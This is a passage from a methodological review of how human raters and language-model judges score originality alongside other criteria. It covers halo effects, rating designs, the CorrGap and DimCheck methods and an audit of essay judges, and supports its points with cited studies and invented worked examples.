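The distractors show that impressions of one criterion affect scores on others, but not whether a different form would help. Ito and Kashima (2024) compared two forms in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*. They collected 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for job applications through a crowdsourcing site. Other workers then scored these texts from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. One form had a single criterion, and the other had all five. Each text received 100 scores per criterion on the single-criterion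 form and 74 to 100 on the joint form.

The average scores barely changed, but workers spread their scores less when they gave all five at once:

| Variance of a worker's scores | Single form | Joint form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, across criteria for one text | 0.538 | 0.338 | −37% |
| Profiles, across criteria for one text | 0.558 | 0.404 | −28% |
| Reviews, across texts for one criterion | 0.947 | 0.744 | −21% |
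| Profiles, across texts for one criterion | 1.019 | 0.907 | −11% |

Ito and Kashima interpret the smaller variance across criteria as evidence of a halo effect. Part of the decrease, however, occurred because workers using the joint form gave fewer 1s and 5s, which also reduced the variance across texts. The differences between criteria still shrank more than the differences between texts, as we would expect from a halo effect.

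Another possible cause is timing, because the single-criterion tasks appeared on different days and a worker's mood may have changed between them. Such shifts would add variance to scores on the single-criterion form without making them more accurate. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which form came first, which matters because hundreds of workers used both.

The researchers proposed a statistical correction for scores from the joint form. A baseline model explains each score by the text's general quality, its particular strength on that criterion, the worker's usual leniency and the leniency that workers show on that criterion. The corrected model adds each worker's impression of each text:

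score = worker's impression of this text + text's strength on this criterion + usual leniency on this criterion + noise

If a worker loves one review, the model can attribute its five high scores to that single impression instead of treating them as five separate pieces of evidence.

To test this, Ito and Kashima took joint-form scores from only five to ten workers and tried to recover the ranking given by the 100 single-form scores. With ten workers, adding the impression raised the correlation with that ranking from 0.08 to 0.39 for the coherence of reviews, and from 0.51 to 0.71 for their readability. Across five criteria and six panel sizes, it beat the baseline in 26 of 30 comparisons for reviews but only 17 of 30 for profiles. A second change, which assumed that scores were equally noisy on every criterion, was less reliable. The paper doesn't compare either version with a plain average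 of the joint scores, so it is unclear whether a developer would gain anything from the model.

### Does halo reach originality ratings?

Neither of these crowdworker studies asked about originality, so they show only that ratings of named properties can bias one another. The studies of creative ideas described earlier are more relevant, but none was designed to measure halo effects.

Diedrich and colleagues' judges tended to rate novel ideas as less useful, with correlations of about −0.5. An ordinary halo pushes ratings together and can't produce a negative correlation, so the judges evidently did more than record one general impression. If h was 0.3 in that study, the true correlation would have been about −0.71. But the judges may also have assumed that strange ideas were impractical, which would exaggerate the trade-off.

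That possibility requires a second term in the model, because novelty can also affect the quality score:

reported quality = Q + kN

If novelty and quality are unrelated, the covariance of the two scores is h + k. If good writing raises originality scores (h = 0.5) and unfamiliarity lowers quality scores by the same amount (k = −0.5), the two biases cancel. The scores then show no correlation, and a developer would wrongly conclude that raters had judged the criteria separately. The earlier finding that predictable wording receives higher helpfulness scores at equal correctness is indirect evidence that k may be negative.

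Si and colleagues' study of research ideas gives a hint about h. After other researchers carried out the AI-generated ideas, the ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.87 points and their novelty scores by 1.05. If disappointment with the results caused the whole fall in novelty, each point lost in effectiveness lowered novelty by 0.56 points. The true figure could be much lower, because the fall may have had other causes. The human ideas don't help estimate it, because neither of their scores changed much.

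Polish and length might raise originality scores, just as a confident tone hid factual errors from raters. Hosking and colleagues found that people prefer longer responses until the text becomes repetitive, so a long answer could score higher on originality only because raters like it more overall. Measuring the effect of polish would require showing raters a plain and a polished version of the same idea.

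### Designs that keep criteria apart

Telling raters to judge each criterion separately is easy, but it isn't enough to prevent halo effects. Thorndike's army officers and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers both had such instructions, and their ratings still showed halo effects. A clear definition is still worthwhile, since raters can't separate two properties if they don't know how they differ.

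Asking about one criterion at a time has the most direct support, from Ito and Kashima's comparison, with the doubts about timing noted above. Collecting five scores this way cost them twice as much, because they paid $0.02 for each single score and $0.05 for all five on one form. The difference would be greater for long stories, because raters would have to reread the whole text for each score.

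A developer can go further and assign each criterion to different people. One person's individual liking for an answer then can't affect both scores, but a rater asked only about originality still notices how good the answer is. Suppose that h is 0.5, novelty and quality are unrelated, and half the variance in each rater's impression of quality is accurate and half is personal error. The two ratings correlate at 0.58 if one person gives both, and at 0.29 if different people give them. Ito and Kashima's study can't test this design separately, because some of their workers scored several criteria on the single form.

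Overall preferences should also come from separate raters who have not just scored individual criteria. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked for errors and from others who had not. For almost every error type, the first group's overall scores were more strongly related to the errors. Scoring originality first may likewise lead raters to give it more weight in their overall preference.

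Randomizing the order of the criteria only prevents the same one from always coming first and influencing the rest. Each rater still sees all the criteria together. Ito and Kashima shuffled the criteria on their joint form, and the scores on different criteria still bunched together. They did not compare shuffled with fixed order, so their data don't show how much shuffling helped.

The most informative check is to plant responses that are high on one criterion and low on another. For the salty sea, a developer could write four answers, with each explanation appearing once with clear prose and once with clumsy prose. Different raters would see each version, so that nobody could spot the edit. Their average originality scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, might be:

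| Explanation | Clumsy prose | Clear prose |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers and evaporation | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Bank account | 3.0 | 3.6 |

In these invented figures, clear prose raises the originality rating by an average of 0.5 points, while the change of explanation raises it by 2.5. Because the developer combined the two properties evenly, their true correlation is zero, so the 0.5 points are a direct measure of the halo effect. But the edit must not change originality itself. Adding a false claim would be a poor choice, because a claim that nobody else makes is unusual, and a rater could fairly score it as original.

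Hosking and colleagues' distractors work on this principle, but they used them to detect the problem, not to train raters to avoid it. They suggest that precise instructions, several examples and well-trained annotators might reduce it, but did not test this. A single entry test would probably not be enough, because *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) found that a rater's halo on one set of behaviour only weakly predicted their halo on another, with average stability coefficients of 0.18 to 0.20. Planted answers would therefore have to appear throughout the work and cover several kinds of prompt.

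## Language models as judges of originality

An LLM judge costs much less than human ratings and needs little more than a new prompt to score originality. But the score may measure something other than originality if the prompt is loosely worded or the judge has nothing suitable to compare the answer with.

### Asking for originality alone

A prompt for an originality judge needs a definition, a scale with described levels, an instruction to ignore other merits and a format for the verdict. For the question about the salty sea, it might contain the following:

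| Part | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | How far the explanation differs from what most competent answers would offer |
| Score of 0 | Nearly everyone would explain it this way |
| Score of 2 | A familiar explanation with one unexpected element |
| Score of 4 | An approach that a well-read person would not expect |
| Ignore | Accuracy, clarity, length, tone and usefulness |
| Verdict | One number from 0 to 4 |

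A string of random letters would score 4 under this definition. That is acceptable if it gets a low score for quality on a separate scale, and the developer can then see why the answer failed.

The judge can also choose between two answers. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, define novelty as how inventively an answer uses the available tools. They tell the judge to ignore feasibility, safety, grammar, length and whether the answer keeps to the problem's constraints. The judge can't declare a tie.

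A judge that must choose between two answers has to pick a winner even when both are equally ordinary. Swapping the order of the answers can also reverse a judge's preference, according to evidence cited in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025). A developer could check for this by running each pair in both orders and recording a tie whenever the verdict changes.

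### How quality enters a creativity prompt

Sprejer and colleagues wrote prompts for ten judges, whose scores they then combined with a trained model. Each judge scores one property from 0.0 to 4.0. The creativity judge's prompt mixes originality with several kinds of quality:

| Part of the prompt | Wording about originality | Wording about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Originality, novel approaches, unconventional thinking | "Engaging presentation", relevance |
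| 0.0–0.9 | Obvious, generic or clichéd | None, apart from failing to engage with the prompt's creative side |
| 2.0–2.9 | Some original thinking | Some effort to be engaging |
| 3.0–3.9 | Clear originality, fresh perspectives | Engaging, practically relevant |
| 4.0 | Remarkable originality | Highly engaging, practical value, inspires the reader |
| Guidelines | Value novel approaches | Relevance and usefulness must be maintained |

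The scale changes meaning as the score rises, because the lowest level is mostly about predictability while the highest also requires an engaging and practical answer. The bank account comparison could lose points because its false claim makes it less useful, even if the judge recognises it as new. Random letters don't fit any level, because they are neither clichéd nor relevant.

This prompt is reasonable for rating creativity in the standard sense, which includes usefulness. But if a developer treats the result as an originality score and adds a helpfulness score to it, usefulness counts twice. The two scores would also tend to correlate even if the judge followed its instructions perfectly.

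Several of the team's other prompts separate the criteria more carefully. The truthfulness judge must not penalise tone or usefulness, and the helpfulness judge must disregard factual accuracy. The creativity prompt has no similar instruction, and adding one wouldn't be enough because it would contradict the definition.

The paper also does not test whether the creativity judge's ratings agree with people's. Its target ratings come from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a professor, a parent and a child.

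In *LLM Review* (2026), GPT-4o scores science fiction stories on aspects such as character depth and world-building, using a 0 to 5 scale that combines originality with quality. A 0 means possible plagiarism and poor quality, while a 5 means highly creative writing of good quality. A polished copy and a clumsy but original story would both have to score somewhere in the middle, so readers can't tell from a 2 or 3 which kind of story GPT-4o was judging.

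### A test that separates novelty from task success

Tan and colleagues tested language models on 300 problems in each of three domains. The MacGyver problems require unusual uses of everyday objects. In HypoGen, the model receives a common research assumption and a new idea that challenges it, and must supply the reasoning that leads from one to the other. In BookMIA, the model receives the opening and ending of a story and writes the middle.

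The team's main measure of what they call divergent creativity is semantic entropy, which needs no judge. At each step of a solution, the model writes ten possible next steps, and a second model groups those with the same meaning. The researchers then calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is each group's share of the total probability. They continue the solution from the most probable step and average the entropy over all the steps. If all ten continuations mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they all differ and are equally probable, it is ln(10), or about 2.30. The 14 models tested on MacGyver scored between 1.96 and 2.19, which left little room to tell them apart.

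Semantic entropy measures how varied a model's ideas are, not whether each idea is original. A model that always explained the salty sea with the bank account comparison would score 0, while one that produced ten different clichés could score 2.30. Three annotators compared models by the breadth of their ideas on 50 MacGyver problems, and semantic entropy agreed moderately with their majority verdicts (kappa 0.56). It correlated more weakly with the novelty of finished solutions, as ranked by the pairwise judge, at 0.31 to 0.47 across four models on MacGyver and 0.23 to 0.48 on BookMIA.

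To check the judge, five students ranked 30 MacGyver solutions by novelty. Their instructions closely matched the judge's, including the rule to ignore feasibility. They first sorted the solutions into four tiers, each illustrated with examples, such as spinning toothbrush bristles in a drill to polish scratched glasses (top tier) and cutting rope with a knife (bottom tier). The students judged each solution by its one or two most unusual uses and chose the lower tier when unsure.

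The judge compared solutions two at a time until it had ranked all 30. Its ranking correlated at 0.80 with the students' average ranking. Correlations between individual students ranged from 0.33 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.49.

These figures make the judge look much better than a person, but the comparison is uneven. An average of five rankings contains less random error than one student's ranking, so it is easier to match. If raters correlate at r with one another, one additional rater should correlate with the average of n others at about

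expected correlation = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

With r = 0.49 and n = 5, the result is 0.64. The judge's 0.80 is still higher, but with only 30 solutions, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.9, which includes 0.64. The judge therefore did about as well as another student, and possibly better.

The solutions also came from models of very different ability, from Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o. If the judge and the students both tended to favour GPT-4o's solutions, some of their agreement could reflect general quality despite the instructions. The result is specific to inventive uses of tools. A story or a research proposal would need a different definition of novelty, which the judge might apply less well.

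For quality, Tan and colleagues used a separate system in which three language model agents discuss a solution before giving a yes or no verdict. On 50 MacGyver solutions, they compared its verdicts on feasibility, safety and effectiveness with the majority votes of five students:

| Method | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4o prompt | 64.7% |
| Three GPT-4o agents | 84.7% |
| Individual students | 80.0% to 84.7% |

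The students judged 52% of the solutions feasible, 90% safe and 22% effective. A judge that called every solution feasible, safe and ineffective without reading it would have been right 73% of the time. The three agents beat that baseline by about 11 points, but the single prompt fell below it. The students' own figures are slightly inflated, because each student's vote counted towards the majority. On 50 BookMIA stories, the agents agreed with the majority of three students on 83.0% of verdicts about coherence, realism and plot completion.

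We can't tell from these results whether language models judge novelty or quality better, since one test uses a rank correlation and the other uses yes-or-no verdicts. But the separate scores show differences between models that a single score could hide. On MacGyver, Vicuna 7B had slightly higher semantic entropy than GPT-4o (2.19 against 2.08), but its overall quality score was 0.22, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o.

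### Judging stories, proposals and unusual uses

Language models did poorly in earlier attempts to use them as judges of creative writing. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues recruited ten creative writers to assess 48 stories with 14 yes-or-no tests of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Stories by language models passed a tenth to a third as many tests as stories by professionals. When language models applied the same tests, none of their assessments correlated positively with the writers'.

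Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones can still fail at this. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and one large open-source model rated every story on 11 criteria without knowing who had written it. The average ratings, out of 5, included:

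| Criterion | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People saw no significant difference between the human and AI stories on any of these criteria, while the judge rated the AI stories higher on all of them. It gave every AI story full marks for originality, so its scores could not help a developer choose the more original of two AI stories. Tutone and colleagues attribute the judge's higher scores to a preference for machine-written text. The human and AI stories were written for different prompts, which may have contributed to the difference in the judge's scores, but there is no evidence in people's ratings that the AI prompts led to more original stories.

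The judge also ranked the human stories differently from the human raters. Agreement was highest for elaboration, meaning detail and development, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 is perfect agreement). It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The correlation was weak but statistically significant for originality, and not significant for novelty. Since those two words mean nearly the same thing, the difference may come from chance or from how the judge interprets each label. A written definition would remove the second possibility.

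The judge also tended to give higher originality scores to stories whose wording was more predictable to it, which suggests that it was not measuring unexpectedness. This resembles the typicality bias found in people's helpfulness ratings, but here it affects the score that should reward unusual text. Some of the effect may reflect the judge's preference for AI stories, if those were also more predictable.

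Other 2026 studies report better agreement, but none shows that LLM judges can replace people. In *Beyond One Path* (2026), people and an LLM judge scored 296 records of what AI agents thought and did while solving problems. Pairwise agreement was 77% for originality, 86% for elaboration and 90% for groundedness (whether an action fits the situation and the available tools).

GPT-5.1 agreed with people about 72% of the time on which of two research proposals was more original, according to *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026). A different judge agreed with people on citation impact 77% of the time. With about 60 comparisons for each criterion, this gap could easily be due to chance.

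In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B rated 139 unusual uses for objects on originality, surprise and utility. Its ratings correlated with the average of two human raters at 0.57 to 0.64, depending on the criterion, and agreement was best on originality. The two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.67 to 0.84, so the model did worse than a person, even though an average is easier to match than one person's ratings.

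Originality therefore isn't always the hardest criterion for a judge. How hard it is relative to the other criteria depends partly on what they are. Whether an agent's action fits its tools is fairly easy to check, while people may reasonably disagree about whether a strange use for a shoe has any utility. The definition of originality probably matters too. Tan and colleagues' judge, which had the highest correlation, looked for the same specific thing as the students.

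### Three kinds of creativity in images

Agreement also varies with the kind of originality, as a study of images shows. *CREward* (Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues, 2025) divides the creativity of an object into geometry (its shape), material (what it seems to be made of) and texture (mainly its colours and patterns). A chair could have an ordinary shape but an unexpected material, such as jelly.

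Five people with design training compared images of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. There were 25 images of each object, arranged in 100 pairs. For each pair, the designers chose the more creative image on each of the three types and overall, or declared a tie. Two vision-language models, which can process images as well as text, received the same instructions. The researchers then ranked the images by how often each won.

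Han and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people more closely than people agreed with one another. As in the MacGyver test, however, they compared the model with an average of five people, and each person with other individuals. The "one more designer" column applies the earlier formula to make the comparison fairer:

| Type | Between two designers | One more designer, against the average | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 27B |
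|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Material | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Texture | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

On this basis, Gemini did about as well as another designer on geometry and material, better on texture, and worse on overall creativity. Gemma matched a designer only on texture. These estimates are approximate because the formula assumes that all the designers agreed with one another about equally.

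All these correlations may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the team chose 20 images of each object to cover a wide range of creativity and added five plain ones as the least creative examples. It is easier to agree that a jelly chair is more creative than a plain chair than to rank two jelly chairs.

The researchers used Gemma's choices on 5,000 other pairs to train CREward, a small reward model with a separate score for each type. Its scores correlated with the designers' average at 0.59 for geometry, 0.72 for material and 0.76 for texture. The texture result is well above Gemma's 0.60, possibly because training on many choices averaged out some of Gemma's inconsistencies.

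CREward has the opposite weakness to the creativity prompt in Sprejer and colleagues' paper. Its training data rests on the assumption that every image meets a minimum standard of quality, so CREward can give a high score to an image that barely resembles the intended object. Han and colleagues recommend using a separate measure of value when quality is uncertain.

### What the judge compares a response with

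A judge that receives only the prompt and one response has to rely on its training to identify usual answers. That training gives it broader knowledge than any one person has, but the judge may rate an idea as new if it was published after the training ended, and it can't measure how often another model repeats the same idea. For research problems, Tan and colleagues relied on language models partly because no panel of people could cover every field, which is also why they didn't check the novelty judge against people on those problems.

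A developer can instead supply a reference set, such as earlier answers or a large collection of web text. The Creativity Index, one of the automatic measures that Tutone and colleagues tested, searches about 1.4 trillion tokens of text for phrases that also appear in a story. For each phrase length L from 5 to 12 words, it calculates the share of the story's words that don't belong to any matching phrase of at least L words, then adds up the eight shares. Its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.07 for creativity and no higher than 0.11 for any other criterion, including originality. Phrase matching can detect copied wording, but a very old plot told in new words would still score well.

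The judge can also see other responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers the question about the salty sea 100 times. In 60 answers, it compares the sea to a pot of soup that gets saltier as the water boils away. It gives the textbook explanation 30 times and the bank account comparison 10 times. In this invented example, rarity is 1 minus the answer's share:

| Answer | Score when seen alone (0–4) | Share of the 100 answers | Rarity |
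|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook explanation | 0.5 | 30% | 0.70 |
| Pot of soup | 3.0 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Bank account | 3.5 | 10% | 0.90 |

A judge that sees one soup answer may score it as original because textbooks rarely use that comparison, though anyone who often uses the model would find it stale. Measuring rarity within the group corrects this but wrongly ranks the textbook explanation above the soup answer. A developer could divide the judge's score by 4 and use either that or the rarity score, whichever is lower. The textbook explanation would then get 0.13, the soup answer 0.40 and the bank account answer 0.88.

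Showing the judge a handful of other responses may not be enough. If an idea appears in a share s of the model's answers, the probability that none of n other responses contains it is (1 − s)^n. With four other responses, a judge would have less than a 3% chance of missing the soup comparison, but a 66% chance of missing an idea that appears in a tenth of the answers. It would need 29 other responses to have a 95% chance of seeing that idea at least once.

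The developer could use less compute by collecting 100 answers in advance, grouping them by meaning as Tan and colleagues do for semantic entropy, and giving the judge a short list of the common ideas and how often each occurs. The developer would need to update the list during training, since a model that learns to avoid the soup comparison may start repeating the bank account comparison.

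## Testing whether a judge's scores are independent

An LLM judge can match people's originality ratings fairly well on average and still give extra points to well-written answers. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much a judge's score on one criterion depends on the others. They have also tested whether it helps to ask for each score in a separate call to the model.

### How one score can lead to the next

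In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, all in one output. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, and consistency is whether the facts match the article. GPT-4's scores for these two criteria correlated at 0.979, while experts' scores correlated at 0.315.

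Stureborg and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. When GPT-4 scored consistency, its own coherence score was already part of the text it was continuing. In a second test, GPT-3.5 Turbo's coherence scores correlated with the experts' at 0.400 when they came first in the output and 0.368 when they came last. The team recommends asking the judge to score only one attribute per output.

The gap between 0.979 and 0.315 probably overstates the effect of sharing an output. Experts gave most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, which left little variation for coherence to correlate with. GPT-4 might have given the two criteria similar scores even in separate outputs, if it was mostly judging overall quality. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, such as the six in the HANNA story dataset, the order in which the prompt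 lists them can also change the scores.

### How CorrGap works

One way to test independence is to change a single property of a text and see which scores change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of such edits and found that language models confused the criteria. But each criterion needs its own carefully designed edits, and some criteria are hard to change without changing others.

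Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, propose a measure called CorrGap that needs no edits. It uses texts that people have already scored on several criteria. For a chosen target criterion, the procedure is:

1. Convert people's scores on every criterion to percentiles, so that criteria with different spreads are comparable.
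2. For each text, calculate the distance between its percentile on the target and its average percentile on the other criteria.
3. Take all the texts with the same human score on the target. Put the half with the larger distances in a mismatched group and the rest in a matched group. Repeat this for every possible score.
4. In each group, correlate the judge's scores on the target with people's scores.

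CorrGap is the absolute difference between the two correlations. A judge whose score for one criterion is influenced by other criteria loses little accuracy in the matched group, because those criteria have roughly the same score as the one being judged. In the mismatched group their scores differ, so the same influence causes more errors.

The third step gives both groups the same mix of true scores. Without it, one group might contain mostly middling texts and the other mostly extreme ones, and that difference could create a gap even if the judge's scores were independent.

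Suppose people have scored eight answers from 1 to 4 for originality and quality. The judge's originality score is two parts true originality and one part quality:

| True originality | Quality, matched group | Judge's score | Quality, mismatched group | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1 | 3.0 |

We can measure the judge's accuracy with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. In the matched group, it orders all six pairs correctly, so tau is 1. In the mismatched group, it places the answer with originality 3 below the answer with originality 2. Five pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is 0.67 and CorrGap is 0.33. Li and Chaturvedi multiply such figures by 100, so they would report this CorrGap as 33.

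### Checking the measure

To check CorrGap, Li and Chaturvedi needed a judge that other criteria could hardly affect. They chose FactScore, which splits a summary into single facts and calculates the share that the source article supports, so clumsy sentences should make little difference to its score. When FactScore rated the consistency of news summaries using three language models, its CorrGap was 5.0 to 5.9, and none of these gaps was statistically significant. When the same models judged consistency from a general prompt, their gaps were 12.0 to 22.4, all significant.

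Next, the researchers added errors to people's scores. Some errors were random, while others pushed a score towards the text's standing on the other criteria. When a third of the scores had the second kind of error, the average p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the scores were independent) was below 4% on three of the four datasets. It was 15% on the fourth, which has only 140 texts. When all the errors were random, the average p-value was about 24%. A well-calibrated test would average about 50% when the scores are independent, so this test may report dependence too readily.

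Errors in the human scores could also produce a gap. If a story's surprise score is far from its other scores, the raters may have misjudged how surprising it was. Even an independent judge would then look inaccurate in the mismatched group. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed with one another about equally in both groups, which counts against this explanation. But annotators could also agree because they all share an error, such as a halo effect.

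### Results for summaries, conversations and stories

The main experiments used four datasets. The figures below are averages for three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B), which wrote out their reasoning before scoring one criterion at a time.

| Dataset | Texts | CorrGap for each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | News summaries | Consistency 20.5, relevance 22.4, coherence 31.8, fluency 34.2 |
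| Topical-Chat | Replies based on a supplied fact | Engaging 1.5, grounded 12.0, coherent 13.9, natural 14.4 |
| HANNA | Stories | Relevance 5.2, coherence 5.4, empathy 5.6, surprise 12.0, complexity 15.1, engagement 17.9 |
| OpinSummEval | Summaries of reviews | Sentiment 12.2, coherence 12.8, readability 13.8, relevance 32.6 |

The criterion closest to originality is HANNA's surprise, which covers only a story's ending. Its gap of 12.0 means the judges' correlation with human ratings was, on average, 0.12 lower in one group of stories than in the other. That is a substantial difference, because these judges' correlations with human ratings averaged only about 0.3 across HANNA's criteria.

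CorrGap is an absolute difference, so chance alone keeps it above zero. FactScore's gaps of 5 to 6 roughly show how large a gap can be without meaning much. HANNA's gaps for relevance, coherence and empathy are about that large, while its gap for surprise is twice as large. But surprise ratings were the least reliable of HANNA's six criteria, so rating errors are a more likely cause of that gap.

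On HANNA, judges that reasoned before scoring also had larger gaps for stories that people rated above 3 out of 5 on the target criterion than for other stories. If originality scores followed the same pattern, they would be least independent for the most original answers, the ones a developer most wants to identify.

Larger models were more independent in some comparisons and less so in others. The table gives average results over all four datasets for judges that reasoned before scoring:

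| Model family | Accuracy, smaller model | Accuracy, larger model | CorrGap, smaller model | CorrGap, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8B, 70B) | 27.1 | 41.5 | 16.6 | 18.3 |
| Gemma (12B, 27B) | 37.4 | 40.4 | 16.8 | 16.1 |
| Qwen (14B, 32B) | 41.0 | 40.7 | 18.7 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (Nano, Mini) | 37.2 | 43.3 | 15.7 | 15.0 |

When the judges scored without reasoning first, the larger Gemma model had the larger gap. A low CorrGap isn't necessarily a good sign, because a judge that scored at random would have a correlation near zero in both groups and therefore almost no gap. The lowest average CorrGap in the study, 11.9, came from the small Llama model in a setup where a grader debates a critic, and its accuracy there was only 21.4.

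### Instructions, joint scoring and edited reasoning

Li and Chaturvedi then tried to reduce the dependence. In the simplest attempt, they defined the other criteria in the prompt and told the judge not to base its score on them. In another experiment, they asked for all the scores in one call, with a separate analysis of each criterion.

Their own method, DimCheck, edits the judge's reasoning. Suppose the judge is scoring the originality of the answer that compares the salty sea to a bank account, and writes that the comparison is fresh but one claim is false. For each of the other criteria, DimCheck uses a language model to delete any evidence that concerns that criterion and not originality. The model would delete the remark about the false claim when checking for evidence about correctness. The judge then gives a new score based on the answer and the shortened reasoning.

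The first number in each cell below is the average CorrGap over all four datasets, and the number in brackets is for HANNA alone:

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call | 18.3 (11.3) | 16.1 (11.4) | 16.4 (11.7) |
| The same, told to ignore other criteria | 18.6 (12.6) | 16.3 (8.5) | 16.1 (9.4) |
| All criteria in one call | 18.9 (13.7) | 15.2 (10.5) | 20.5 (14.2) |
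| One criterion per call, with DimCheck | 16.4 (11.1) | 14.2 (10.1) | 13.9 (10.9) |

The instruction made almost no difference overall. On stories, it reduced the gap for Gemma and Qwen but increased it for Llama. Compared with joint scoring, separate calls reduced the average gap considerably for Qwen and slightly for Llama, but increased it for Gemma.

DimCheck reduced the average gap for all three judges by 1.9 to 2.5 points and barely changed their accuracy. Most of the gap remained, however. The improvement on HANNA was only 0.2 to 1.3 points, so DimCheck is unlikely to help much with scoring stories for originality.

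The effect is limited, apparently because deleting irrelevant evidence from a judge's explanation rarely changes the score. On HANNA, DimCheck changed between 61% and 90% of the judges' explanations but only 3% to 7% of their scores. It does seem to find the right sentences. When three people compared pairs of explanations, a majority agreed with DimCheck in 85% to 95% of cases about which one contained less irrelevant evidence. But the judge still receives the whole text when it scores again, so the same evidence can affect the score without appearing in the explanation.

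The method is also slow. With Llama 3.3 70B, scoring the news summaries took about 20 minutes and editing the reasoning took another 120. The researchers trained a smaller model to do the editing in one step, which took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

### An audit of essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures halo effects without using human scores as the standard for each criterion. Its 12 judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five writing competencies, giving all five scores in one call. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data, but no outside body recorded when.

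The analysis begins with a statistical model that predicts every score from the essay's overall standard, the judge's severity, the difficulty of the competency and which repetition of the scoring it was. The next step is to calculate how far each actual score departs from the prediction:

residual = (actual score − predicted score) / expected spread

Suppose the model predicts scores of 120, 120, 80, 120 and 80 for an essay's five competencies, and a judge gives 160, 160, 120, 160 and 120. All five residuals are positive. If the same judge scores another essay below the prediction on all five competencies, its residuals rise and fall together. The residual halo is the average correlation between residuals across the ten pairs of competencies. It averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

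Sunkavalli had planned to compare this mean with the residual halo of trained human raters, which averaged 0.148. The difference of 0.116 narrowly exceeded the margin of 0.10 set in advance, so language models seemed to have a stronger halo effect. But the people had scored different essays, in English, on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the language models score the same English essays on the same traits and fitted one statistical model to everyone's scores:

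| English essays | Median language model | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This reversed the result, since no language model had a higher residual halo than the more affected human rater on either set. However, the human raters' figures also rose, from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although their scores had not changed. A likely reason is that the new model included 11 language models and only two people. Its estimate of each essay's standard then mostly followed the language models, so any view the people held about an essay as a whole became a residual. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with people unresolved and notes that the second check came only after the first result was known.

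In a further experiment outside the original plan, six low-cost judges scored each competency of 125 essays in a separate call. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it decreased for five of the six. Some of this decrease may be due to randomness in how the judges chose their scores. Separate calls give each score its own random error, which can mask a halo, as it does in human ratings.

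### Why separate calls helped more in one study

Separate calls roughly halved the halo measure for essays but had uneven effects on CorrGap. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | CorrGap study | Essay audit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Summaries, conversations and stories | School essays |
| Judges compared | Three open models | Six low-cost models |
| Before each score | A written analysis | No analysis |
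| Measure | Loss of accuracy when criteria diverge | Correlation between the judge's own residuals |
| Effect of separate calls | Smaller gap for two judges, larger for one | Smaller halo for five judges out of six |

The difference in measures may explain much of this. Suppose a judge scores several criteria in one call, its first score happens to be a point too high, and the later scores follow it. The residuals then rise together, which increases residual halo. CorrGap may hardly change, because a random error lowers accuracy in both the matched and mismatched groups. Separate calls prevent this copying, so they should reduce residual halo more than they change CorrGap.

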